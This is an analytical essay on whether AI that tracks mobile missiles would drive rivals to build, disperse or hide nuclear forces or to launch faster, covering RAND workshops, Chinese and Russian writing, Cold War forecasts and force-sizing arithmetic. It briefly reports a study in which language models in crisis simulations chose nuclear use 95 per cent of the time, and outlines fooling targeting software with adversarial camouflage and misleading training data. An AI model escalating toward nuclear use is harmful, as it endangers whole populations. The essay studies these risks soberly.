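Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May and worked through four imagined futures. In one, Russia had gained a large lead in nuclear arms after a treaty collapsed. In another, Pakistan had used small nuclear weapons to make India withdraw an invading force. The participants filled in each country's weapons and sensors and considered where that country might want to use AI. On 25 May, 19 people met in San Francisco. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. This group disagreed about whether AI could track retaliatory forces. The last workshop, in Arlington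 on 9 June, had 15 participants, including people from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. RAND asked them how they would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised. To protect their own launchers from a rival's AI, they suggested attacking the rival's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought AI would be unable to do the hardest tasks even in 2040 and would never, for instance, reliably tell launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" thought AI would expose existing forces or upset the nuclear balance in some other serious way, and some of them wanted all algorithms kept well away from nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary could trick the AI. They thought B might relax if it trusted its ability to fool A's software, but an attacker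 might also strike because it thought it could fool the victim's warning system.

The Alarmists argued that a targeting system can be destabilising merely by being perceived as capable. Geist and Lohn agree, and add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works, because it adds to uncertainty. They cite the precedent of missile defence, which in their view unsettled the arms competition despite never being viable.

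The workshops are weak evidence for what rivals believe. At most 50 people took part, all at meetings in the United States, and the paper doesn't report how many held each view. Geist and Lohn suspect they heard from too few Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. Above all, the participants were predicting how a foreign government would feel.

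B can only act on what it believes, so that part of the perception thesis needs no survey to support it. The thesis is disputed on whether B will tend to believe in capabilities that A lacks, since B could just as well dismiss a capability that A has. Writing from China and Russia gives some idea of which mistake their analysts are more likely to make.

### What Chinese analysts fear

Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, has gathered the largest body of evidence. Her *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) reported a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy from universities, military institutes and defence companies. Most discussed ways to make existing military equipment work better. According to Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the review found that Chinese authors, unlike American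 military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives.

A false negative here means failing to see an attack coming and respond in time, and a false positive means seeing an attack that isn't there. Missed attacks enter the hedging calculation through p, and false alarms enter it through r. An analyst who considers only missed attacks uses the threshold of 0.1 per cent when the right one may be 1.1 per cent.

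Chinese writers do consider false alarms. In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman said that Chinese military planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, which someone could cause by feeding false information into their systems. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, whose author used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. They also found several studies by military engineers on suppressing false alarms in warning satellites, but few proposals for political rules that would slow the response.

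Strategic analysts address A's targeting software more directly. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a report that Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng published at Tsinghua University in August 2018. They argued that AI could do harm without destroying the basis of deterrence, just by weakening the credibility of retaliation. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern, and they foresaw pressure to launch first and an arms race in which states might deploy unsafe AI. But they thought the problem was partly solvable. A state could harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors or deceive the enemy's software, and better reconnaissance might even calm two governments that had trouble guessing each other's intentions.

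These arguments closely resemble those Geist and Lohn published the same year, including the idea of fooling a tracking system with adversarial networks. Saalman notes that Western writing informs Chinese academic work on the subject. An American analyst who reads the Tsinghua report as independent proof of Chinese fear may therefore be reading arguments that came from RAND. The fear may still be sincere, since a Chinese planner could read an American paper about tracking launchers and reasonably conclude that Americans were thinking about doing it.

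Other Chinese experts are much less worried. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports an active dispute. A *PLA Daily* article warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate. According to a March 2025 analysis from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, American uses of AI would lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. But a 2020 article pointed out that drones with conventional warheads do little damage to hardened silos, and that mountains, caves and distance would protect launchers from them. Its author also doubted that any navy could deploy enough underwater drones to follow submarines across an ocean.

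Chinese analysts also write about opportunities, such as using cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that American missile submarines pass through. Yuan (2026) describes AI as critical to the Chinese military's programme of "intelligentisation". A state can want the same technology it fears in a rival's hands, and the fear and the desire probably strengthen each other.

### From published fear to policy

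These authors do not set China's nuclear policy, and China's official documents are more guarded. In a November 2025 white paper quoted by Saalman, the government promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires, while improving early warning, command, rapid response and the ability to penetrate missile defences. Fear of American AI could explain this programme, but fear of American missile defence or of accurate American missiles could explain it equally well.

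Satellite images show that China is building hundreds of silos, but the reason is harder to know, as Kulacki (2024) observes in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) explains the build-up, along with China's move towards launching before enemy warheads land, as something the military had long wanted and Xi Jinping has allowed. If so, the silos would be poor evidence that anyone in Beijing is afraid of AI. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that its own survey of experts has limited power to predict policy because Beijing says so little about its nuclear plans.

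Chinese fear may also have better grounds than the phrase "worst-case planning" suggests. Talmadge (2019) writes that the United States has strongly resisted acknowledging that it and China are each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, and has instead pursued damage limitation. Even the Obama administration avoided describing the relationship as one of mutual assured destruction. A Chinese analyst therefore has reason to think that Washington would like to be able to destroy China's missiles, but has to guess how far AI has brought it towards that goal.

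The Russian evidence is thinner. Geist and Lohn describe a "vociferous debate" in Russia's military press over how vulnerable the country's nuclear forces are, and say that Russian analysts tend to assume American capabilities pose a dire threat. Yet the example they cite is a 2016 article in a military academy's journal, in whose title three Russian authors call the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike on Russia dubious. At least some Russian specialists were publicly arguing against the worst case.

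Russian weapons may be more revealing than Russian articles, because they cost money. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a slide of a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry an enormous warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a sign that Russian leaders doubted their other weapons would survive an American attack and get through American defences. This is plausible, but those doubts would concern American missiles, sensors and interceptors in general. The drone shows that Russia was willing to pay for an extreme hedge, but it is weak evidence of how Russia judges American AI.

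Some Chinese and Russian analysts have published the kind of fears the worst-case argument predicts, and others in both countries have published rebuttals. No public document shows a Chinese or Russian planner choosing a number because of what American AI might do.

### What Washington assumed about Moscow

Enough American planning from the Cold War is now public to show how one government dealt with the same problem. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said publicly that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it (McNamara, 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). He said planners had to be conservative about both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions.

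McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that delivering 400 of them on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The United States could have lost four-fifths of these weapons and still had 440. McNamara believed the Soviet Union was not seriously trying to get a first-strike capability, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep enough forces to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended.

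The word "plausible" leaves a good deal to judgement. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* similarly says that the force should be large enough for the worst conditions that planners could "reasonably" postulate. B's analysts cannot tell from either word whether a 90 per cent chance of finding a truck is reasonable to postulate or absurd.

McNamara also saw where this kind of planning led. In June 1967 he called it an "insane road" that both countries were following, according to the National Security Archive (2021). At a summit in New Jersey that month, he explained to a bemused Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, why missile defences were destabilising. Three months later he was still recommending that planners assume the worst plausible case.

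When Wohlstetter (1974) wrote *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, critics of American policy believed that officials invariably overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. Their best example was the "missile gap", a period of about three years when Americans wrongly expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental missiles faster than the United States. Wohlstetter set out to test whether that error was typical.

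Wohlstetter went through the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and collected 51 long-range predictions of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. In February 1962, for example, McNamara predicted between 350 and 650 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1967. Wohlstetter preferred these statements to intelligence reports because the secretary used them to argue for weapons programmes and had said that the top of his range was higher than anything in the national intelligence estimates. Any exaggeration in Washington should therefore have shown up in the statements. He compared the predictions with what the Soviet Union had built by mid-1972 and found that the Americans had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments, for far longer than the missile gap had lasted.

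Even during the missile gap, the Americans overestimated only part of the Soviet missile force. They overestimated the first Soviet intercontinental missile programme, whose size the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had done his best to exaggerate, but they badly underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. By 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out in the total number of launchers.

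McNamara's speech and Wohlstetter's count are compatible. A government can forecast too few enemy missiles and still keep a large margin in its own forces, and the margin of 2,200 weapons over 400 would have made up for many low forecasts. Low forecasts are a reason to keep such a margin. But they undermine the claim that officials who say they assume the worst always exaggerate the threat.

The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be, because a single misjudgement about Soviet plans could have spoiled the forecasts for several years in a row. They also cover only one rivalry. An earlier overview of China's arsenal from the Federation of American Scientists put the stockpile at about 200 warheads, half of what analysts had previously thought, and called past American projections for China highly inflated. Perhaps forecasters simply underestimated the Soviet Union,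 which was building quickly, and overestimated China, which was building slowly. The argument has lasted despite these weaknesses, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) updated Wohlstetter's work to dispute the view that American weapons programmes cause arms races.

Wohlstetter's second objection was that a large enough threat can persuade a government that a response is pointless, so fear of AI may not lead to more weapons. McNamara's main argument against a heavy missile defence was that the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding missiles. Similarly, if the analysts come to think that A can find nearly all of B's trucks, extra trucks might prevent the disaster only 5 per cent of the time. With r at 1 per cent, the threshold would then rise to 22 per cent, and B would do better to stop building trucks and look for another response.

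Budgets set a limit as well. Wohlstetter recalls a 1958 study in which the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West would then build half a million to destroy those missiles. At the prices of the time, the half-million would have cost more than America's national product. Governments want things other than safety from attack, and they stop building long before that point. American spending on strategic forces had been falling since 1961.

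This history is less reassuring for B. Wohlstetter could check the forecasts because the United States later counted the launchers, but satellite photographs taken a few years later won't reveal whether B's analysts overestimated or underestimated A's software.

### When belief runs ahead of performance

Horowitz's theory of when people are likely to overrate or underrate a technology divides its life into three stages. At first people expect more than it can do, and users who trust it stop looking for its mistakes. In 2003, American forces operating Patriot missile batteries fired on their own side because they trusted the system too much to tell friend from foe. Disappointments and accidents then lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, which produces a "trust gap". In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading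 ones were mature, and their army probably fought worse for it. People come to judge the technology accurately only with experience, in a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

Horowitz is mainly describing people who use a technology, but the theory also suggests how B's fears might develop. Suppose A's software can at first find 20 per cent of B's trucks, but B, impressed by demonstrations and headlines, believes it can find 60 per cent. To keep 30 trucks after an attack, B builds 75 when 38 would be enough. Some years later the software can find 60 per cent, but after some embarrassing failures B believes it can find only 40 per cent. If B has therefore cut its force to 50 trucks, only 20 would survive. The worst-case argument describes the first period well, but in the second the danger to B comes from complacency.

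The two countries may also learn at different speeds. A can test its software and run exercises with it, so A should eventually find out roughly what the software can do. B sees few of the results and may never form an accurate estimate. B could remain too fearful for years after A's officers had lost faith in the system, or not fearful enough after they had regained it. Too little fear would be worse, because A would then have a capability it trusted and B would have no defence against it.

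Horowitz gives no dates for his stages. He calls the curve notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, caught on without any hype. Experts can also start out too sceptical. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research, a forecast that AI has already beaten. B's planners therefore shouldn't assume that current claims about military AI must be exaggerated because the technology is new.

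He also predicts that the states that feel most vulnerable will take the greatest risks. They may be tempted to accept unreliable AI in their nuclear systems, while a state that is confident in its retaliatory force has little reason to do so. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as vulnerable states, and suggests that confidence in American forces may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic. In the hedging model, vulnerable states start with a higher p and are the most likely to adopt hedges with a high r.

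### Is the fear of nuclear AI overstated?

Horowitz also sets out the case that the danger is exaggerated. Many of the alarming scenarios depend on governments behaving foolishly. Armed forces want their equipment to work, and the difficulty of proving that AI is reliable is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, especially over nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this case and the alarming one could each be right at different stages.

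AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues more forcefully that no president or party leader would hand the most important decision of their life to AI. It responds to a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The commentary cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Secret projects might not appear in such a list, but the finding is consistent with Chinese law and practice, under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

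This is a good argument against the fear that governments will let AI fire nuclear weapons. But B still has reason to worry about its trucks, because A's president could keep complete control over every launch and still have software that finds them. The same commentary lists arms racing and misperception among the ways AI could make war more likely.

It adds that leaders seem to treat AI as a contest with one winner. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 per cent as many, but according to the commentary, probably no government would accept 16 per cent of its rival's AI capability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans had expected, commentators in the United States immediately called it a "Sputnik moment". That is evidence about public debate, not about what planners wrote down. B's planners read the same news,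 so it may influence them, but B doesn't need AI as good as A's to keep 30 trucks hidden.

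## Responding with larger, dispersed or better hidden forces

B's planners use the survival fraction they have chosen to work out how many weapons to order. If B wants R warheads left after an attack and expects a fraction s to survive, it needs R/s. If each truck carries one warhead and B wants 40 to survive, it needs 100 trucks at a survival fraction of 0.4, and 400 if it fears that the fraction is 0.1. A change in B's belief can quadruple the requirement even if A has done nothing.

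Each further drop of 0.1 in the fraction of trucks assumed to survive adds more trucks to B's order than the last. Lowering the fraction from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 33 trucks, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 200. B's analysts might argue, with little evidence on either side, over whether A would find eight trucks in ten or nine, and planning for nine instead of eight would double the size of the force.

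B can save a lot of money by taking A's limited supply of warheads into account. In the earlier example, A could spare enough W88s to cover about 133 trucks. If that limit holds, B would need only 173 trucks, rather than 400, to keep 40 when A finds nine in ten. A could raise the limit by building more warheads, but by RAND's figure it would need three for every truck B added, unless it moved cruise missiles close to B's border.

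### What each response buys

B could also reach 400 warheads by putting four on each of 100 trucks, if the trucks could carry a missile that large. Ten surviving trucks would then carry 40 warheads. This would cost less than building 300 more trucks, but A would remove four warheads with each truck it destroyed, so each truck would be a more tempting target. The number of surviving warheads would also be less predictable. If the trucks survive independently, it would typically differ from the average of 40 by about 12 with 100 trucks and by about 6 with 400.

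Warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can take years to produce. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2023 China had about 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. They think this stockpile could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that China would have to produce more material to add another 1,000 by 2035.

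Dispersal needs no new warheads. B's trucks normally sit in a few garrisons, where A can find them without AI, and practised crews can spread them over forest roads within hours or days. But a truck in the forest is useful only if it has its warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, many in a hardened complex in the Qinling mountains. To disperse armed launchers, China's leaders would have to hand warheads to the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The leaders have recently purged its commanders and seem unlikely to trust it with warheads in normal times. Dispersing warheads also gives up some of the protection that central storage provides against theft and unauthorised launch. A state that waits for a crisis keeps control for longer, but sends out its warheads when its rival is most nervous.

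The Rocket Force also trains launcher drivers to fire missiles and trains measurement specialists to take command. A unit could then keep working after losing its officers, though more people would know how to launch missiles.

Tunnels can hide launchers from satellites altogether. Kristensen and colleagues argue that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had just completed a study of how to defeat underground and concealed facilities. The board published no details, so Chinese planners have to guess what it found.

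Hiding the vehicle may not be enough. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, asserts that AI combined with phone hacks, drones and sensors in space can now track and destroy mobile targets, including many missiles. His example is a car-insurance app that uses drivers' phones to record where and how they drive. The comparison is limited because drivers choose to install the app to get a discount. B should make sure that its crews leave their phones in the barracks.

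Decoys are cheap, and in the earlier example 200 of them left A with about 295 possible targets, of which only 95 were real launchers. The decoys make B safer by making its force look about three times as large, but A may respond by ordering enough warheads for all 295 targets. B could announce that 200 of its launchers were fakes without saying which ones, but A would have no easy way to check.

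Better image analysis does little to endanger hardened silos, because they don't rely on hiding. Empty silos can also serve as decoys. Suppose B puts 100 missiles in 320 silos and A can't tell which silos hold them. If A has warheads for only 200 silos and destroys every one it aims at, about 38 missiles survive on average. Active defence, which tries to stop a warhead just before it reaches the silo, would save a few more. New delivery systems, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, mainly help the surviving weapons get past a rival's defences.

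| Response | Cost and speed | What A can see | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads per missile | Moderate; years if B lacks material | Very little | Each launcher is a better target |
| More launchers | High; years | Factories, bases and exercises | A may suspect a planned first strike |
| Dispersal | Low; hours or days | Trucks leaving their garrisons | Looser control over armed weapons |
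| Decoys and camouflage | Low; weeks or months | Objects that may be launchers | A may overcount B's force |
| Silos and active defence | High; years | Large construction sites | Missiles that B may feel it must fire early |
| New delivery systems | Very high; often a decade or more | Flight tests | Unfamiliar weapons that A may misjudge |

If B were worried only about A's software, it would probably start with camouflage and dispersal, because A can update a program much faster than B can build a silo. So a state that builds hundreds of silos is probably worried about other things as well.

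### Fooling the software

Better camouflage could in principle restore B's confidence without any new missiles. B doesn't have A's software, so its engineers would first train their own detector on overhead photographs of B's trucks. They would calculate which small changes to a photograph lower the detector's score for "truck", print netting with a pattern that has that effect, and fly a drone over it to check that it works.

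The pattern might also work against A, since this kind of attack doesn't require access to the trained system, according to Geist and Lohn. Researchers have made software assign whatever label they chose to a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. B could also spoil the data that A trains on by choosing its behaviour to set a false precedent, a tactic Geist and Lohn mention. If B's trucks parked near bridges for years, A's software might come to associate launchers with bridges, and B could park the trucks elsewhere in a war.

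Suppose B needs 40 trucks to survive, and the netting would raise the fraction that survive from 0.1 to 0.8. If B were sure of this, it would need 50 trucks instead of 400. But suppose its engineers are only 90 per cent sure. Out of 100 trucks, an average of 73 would survive, though only 10 would if the netting failed. A planner who insists on 40 survivors even if the netting fails still has to order 400 trucks, so the netting saves money only if B's leaders will accept some risk of having fewer than 40 survivors.

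The engineers also have little basis for the 90 per cent. They have tested the pattern on their own detector, but A might retrain its software on pictures of the nets or combine photographs with radar, which responds to metal and shape more than to a printed pattern. If A learned to see through the nets, it would have good reason to keep this secret, and B would go on relying on nets that no longer worked. That failure would expose every truck under the same kind of net, so B would do better to use several kinds, along with decoys and tunnels.

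Participants at RAND's last workshop discussed these techniques and reached no consensus. Geist and Lohn suggest that most of the participants may not have known the technical details. The officials who decide whether B needs the other 350 trucks could easily lack that knowledge too.

### What a buildup can reveal about its cause

B's warheads also have to get through A's missile defences. If a fraction s of them survive A's first strike and a fraction q of the survivors get through, B needs R/(s × q) warheads for R to arrive. With R at 40, s at 0.4 and no defences, B needs 100. It needs 400 if A's sensors cut s to 0.1, if A's defences cut q to 0.25, or if the sensors halve s and the defences halve q. It also needs 400 if its leaders decide that a great power should be able to deliver 160 warheads instead of 40.

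An analyst who counts 400 warheads can't tell from that number alone which of these happened. AI could lower s by finding more launchers, but more accurate missiles would lower it too. The analyst can narrow the possibilities by looking at the timing of the buildup, the kind of weapons the state bought and what its leaders said when they made the decision.

Some buildups have publicly stated reasons that don't involve AI. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron disclosed plans to enlarge France's arsenal to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

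### Russia's Sarmat missile

Around 2000, Russia was relying on mobile missiles to keep its force safe and scrapping large silo-based missiles inherited from the Soviet Union. It later reversed this policy and developed the RS-28 Sarmat, another large silo-based missile with several warheads. Western theorists generally consider such missiles destabilising because they are well suited to a first strike and vulnerable to one.

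Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders had come to fear that the United States could find their mobile missiles. In their reading, Russia intends to launch during an American attack rather than after it. Russia also planned an active defence system, Mozyr, meant to make incoming warheads explode slightly short of a silo so that the missile inside would survive. Both measures fit the worst-case argument well, because a missile that doesn't depend on hiding loses little when a rival gets better at searching.

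Geist and Lohn also write that progress in AI was contributing to the decision, but they cite no Russian official or document to support this. AI is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Russia was already working on Sarmat in the early 2010s, when software was only beginning to recognise objects in photographs reliably.

Missile defence explains Russia's Sarmat heavy missile better than fear of AI does. When Vladimir Putin presented Sarmat in March 2018, he described Russia's new weapons as an answer to American missile defences, and a heavy missile can carry many warheads and decoys to get past them. Russia also needed to replace an ageing Soviet missile whose manufacturer was in Ukraine. Russia kept its mobile launchers too, which it would have had less reason to do if it had lost confidence in them. Fear of AI may have added to an older fear of American sensors, but the public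 evidence does not distinguish the two.

### China's expansion

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and, by Kristensen and colleagues' estimate, about 620 in July 2026. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields (120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin), and it is building 30 more for liquid-fuel missiles in mountainous areas. Including mobile launchers, China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, though perhaps only a little over 300 have missiles assigned.

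The Pentagon says China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Growing from 620 to 1,000 by then would require China to add about 95 warheads a year, twice its average since 2019. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's current figure only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of those silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but they accept that China could have loaded the silos unobserved.

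American forecasts of Chinese nuclear forces have been both too high and too low. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but that year the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s. More recent forecasts may have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

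Warhead numbers so far don't support the view of some American officials that China is seeking parity with the United States. The Pentagon's highest projection was 1,500 warheads by 2035, less than half the current American stockpile, and its recent reports have left that projection out.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest alternative account, drawing on Chinese-language sources. China built its force of the 1980s to strike Soviet cities, and it could hardly reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011, China's leaders began to treat the United States as the chief threat, and in 2015–16, while Xi Jinping was reorganising the armed forces, they fixed the size of the new force. On this account, China first raised R, the number of warheads it wanted to be able to deliver against the United States. Zhang thinks the strongest motive was concern that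 American weapons and missile defences would lower both s and q, leaving China too little to retaliate with.

If Zhang is right, China's leaders chose the scale of the buildup at least a year and a half before the Tsinghua report by Chen and Zhu appeared in August 2018. The report, which recommended stronger silos as one remedy for AI-assisted attack, therefore could not have prompted that decision, even though China began to build its silo fields afterward, in 2020. Saalman notes that China's 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only briefly, in connection with the security of nuclear power. Chinese leaders may still have thought of AI as part of a general improvement in American sensors, or adjusted their plans later because of it.

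The silos fit several explanations. They lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other known bases for intercontinental missiles, and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, so China was probably concerned about precise conventional weapons, among other things. Like Sarmat, the silos could also be a precaution against adversaries getting better at finding hidden launchers. China is also trying to make its forces harder to detect. Fear of AI would explain this more directly, but hiding launchers from software usually hides them from human analysts too, so the effort may not be a response to AI.

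Xi appealed to both prestige and fear in a speech in December 2012, soon after taking power. According to an internal summary described by The Japan Times (2024), he called the missile force a "pillar of our status as a great power" and told its generals to plan for intervention by a "powerful enemy". Domestic politics may also have played a part, since the armed forces had long wanted a larger arsenal. American intelligence later found that corruption had left some of the silos with lids that didn't work properly, which suggests that the officials who approved them gave little thought to retaliation.

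Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, explains that American debates about disarming rivals, and the official commitment to damage limitation, have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war and not just to deter one. A Chinese planner who believes this will worry about any technology that would help the United States fight such a war, whether AI, a better interceptor or a more accurate missile, so the fear of AI is hard to separate from the other fears. AI could be making that worry worse today, but it probably didn't determine the original size of the buildup.

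### American calls for new defences

Some specialists in the United States say the country needs new weapons because of AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that the country's planned forces can't preserve its security by themselves, because AI may speed up the discovery of ways to defeat them. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

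Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing systems would be enough and would rather prepare many different means of attack, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. Variety could make it harder for a rival to defeat every system. If a rival's AI had a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of three systems, and the chances were independent, its chance of defeating all three would be one in a thousand. If all three depended on the same command network, though, one successful cyberattack could disable them together. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could set off a destabilising arms race.

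This is much more direct evidence of AI's influence than anything in the Russian or Chinese cases, but it concerns a proposal, not weapons the United States has bought. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this hardly reassures them, because another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. They are right about the secrecy, but it also means that a lack of evidence can never make them less worried. They also think it reasonable to guess that adversaries are using AI agents, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate "tens of thousands of breakthroughs" in military technology every week.

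The national laboratories would also benefit if Washington accepted the argument, because the proposals by Generous and colleagues include a large computing centre there for defence research. The country may well need one, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of the case comes from fear of foreign AI and how much from a laboratory's ordinary wish for better equipment.

Other American decisions have more familiar causes. President Trump announced the Golden Dome programme in January 2025 to improve defences against air and missile attack. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House lists the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup among the main obstacles to extending it. American officials could become concerned about that buildup by counting silos in satellite photographs, without estimating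 what Chinese AI could do.

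## Responding with faster launch or delegated authority

If B's planners don't trust their trucks to survive an attack, they can plan to fire the missiles before A's warheads land. Suppose B has 100 trucks, each carrying one missile, and expects 10 to survive. If B plans to fire on warning, and the warning and the order arrive in time in 80 per cent of cases, it can fire all 100 missiles in those cases. In the other 20 per cent it is no better off than before and can fire only 10, so the average is 82. To have 82 missiles left after waiting out the attack, B would need 820 trucks. A state that already has warning satellites and radars can therefore save a great deal of money by launching faster instead of building more trucks.

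States turn to launch on warning when they fear losing their weapons, and to predelegation when they fear losing their leaders. Predelegation means giving commanders below the national leader advance authority to use nuclear weapons. A state that fears its officers will be dead, too slow or unwilling to fire may consider automated retaliation, in which a machine takes over part or all of the decision.

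Horowitz writes that AI may also speed up conventional war so much that a government fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Such a government might respond by launching on warning or delegating launch authority in advance. But he adds that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine deterrence. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, because an attack on one would then threaten the other.

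### Minutes from warning to launch

To launch on warning, B needs a satellite to detect the heat of the rising missiles. It may also wait for radar to confirm the warning once the missiles climb above the horizon. Officers then assess the warning and brief the leader. If the leader decides to fire, crews have to receive the order, check that it is genuine and launch. Real timings are secret and vary between countries, so the minutes below are illustrative. The first column is for missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive from another continent, and the second is for missiles that take 10 minutes to arrive from a submarine near the coast.

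| Step | 30-minute attack | 10-minute attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar confirms it | 9 | 2 |
| Officers assess it and brief the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Crews receive and check the order | 3 | 3 |
| Missiles launch and get clear | 4 | 4 |
| Left for the leader to decide | 10 | 3 too few |

In the 10-minute attack, B would launch three minutes too late even if its leader decided instantly. If it skipped the radar check and kept its crews ready to fire in two minutes, its leader would have one minute to decide. If it gave launch authority to commanders who see the warning themselves, it would need neither the briefing nor the order, and each commander would have three minutes. A machine would need almost none of that time. B can gain time only by giving up a check, putting its crews under more strain or taking the leader out of the decision.

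A's targeting software doesn't make its missiles fly faster, so most of these figures stay the same. But it can make B less willing to wait, because B can risk waiting only if it expects enough trucks to survive. A leader who is sure that 40 trucks will survive can let a doubtful warning pass and see whether anything explodes. If the same leader comes to believe that A can find nearly all the trucks, waiting seems likely to cost B its ability to retaliate.

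### If the leaders are dead

B may also fear that A will kill its leaders or cut them off before they can give an order. It could respond by delegating launch authority to commanders in advance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. Delegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Suppose ten commanders have the authority, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of using it wrongly. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent.

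The Soviet Union tried to limit this risk with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system did nothing until someone switched it on. It then used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that it had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. In most accounts, Horowitz adds, Perimeter would also have fired communication rockets to carry the launch order to other commanders. Horowitz also notes that experts still dispute how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

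Perimeter is therefore a precedent for delegated retaliation, but a poor one for a machine that decides alone, because a human officer still made the final decision. Unlike launch on warning, it waited for an explosion, so a faulty satellite could not have set it off. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it fundamentally defensive. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to hurry, because retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed. The danger comes from rarer combinations of events, such as an accidental explosion at a weapons depot during a communications failure.

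Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own AI-based dead hand because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond. Very few specialists agree. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could strengthen nuclear stability in other ways, insist that accountable people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

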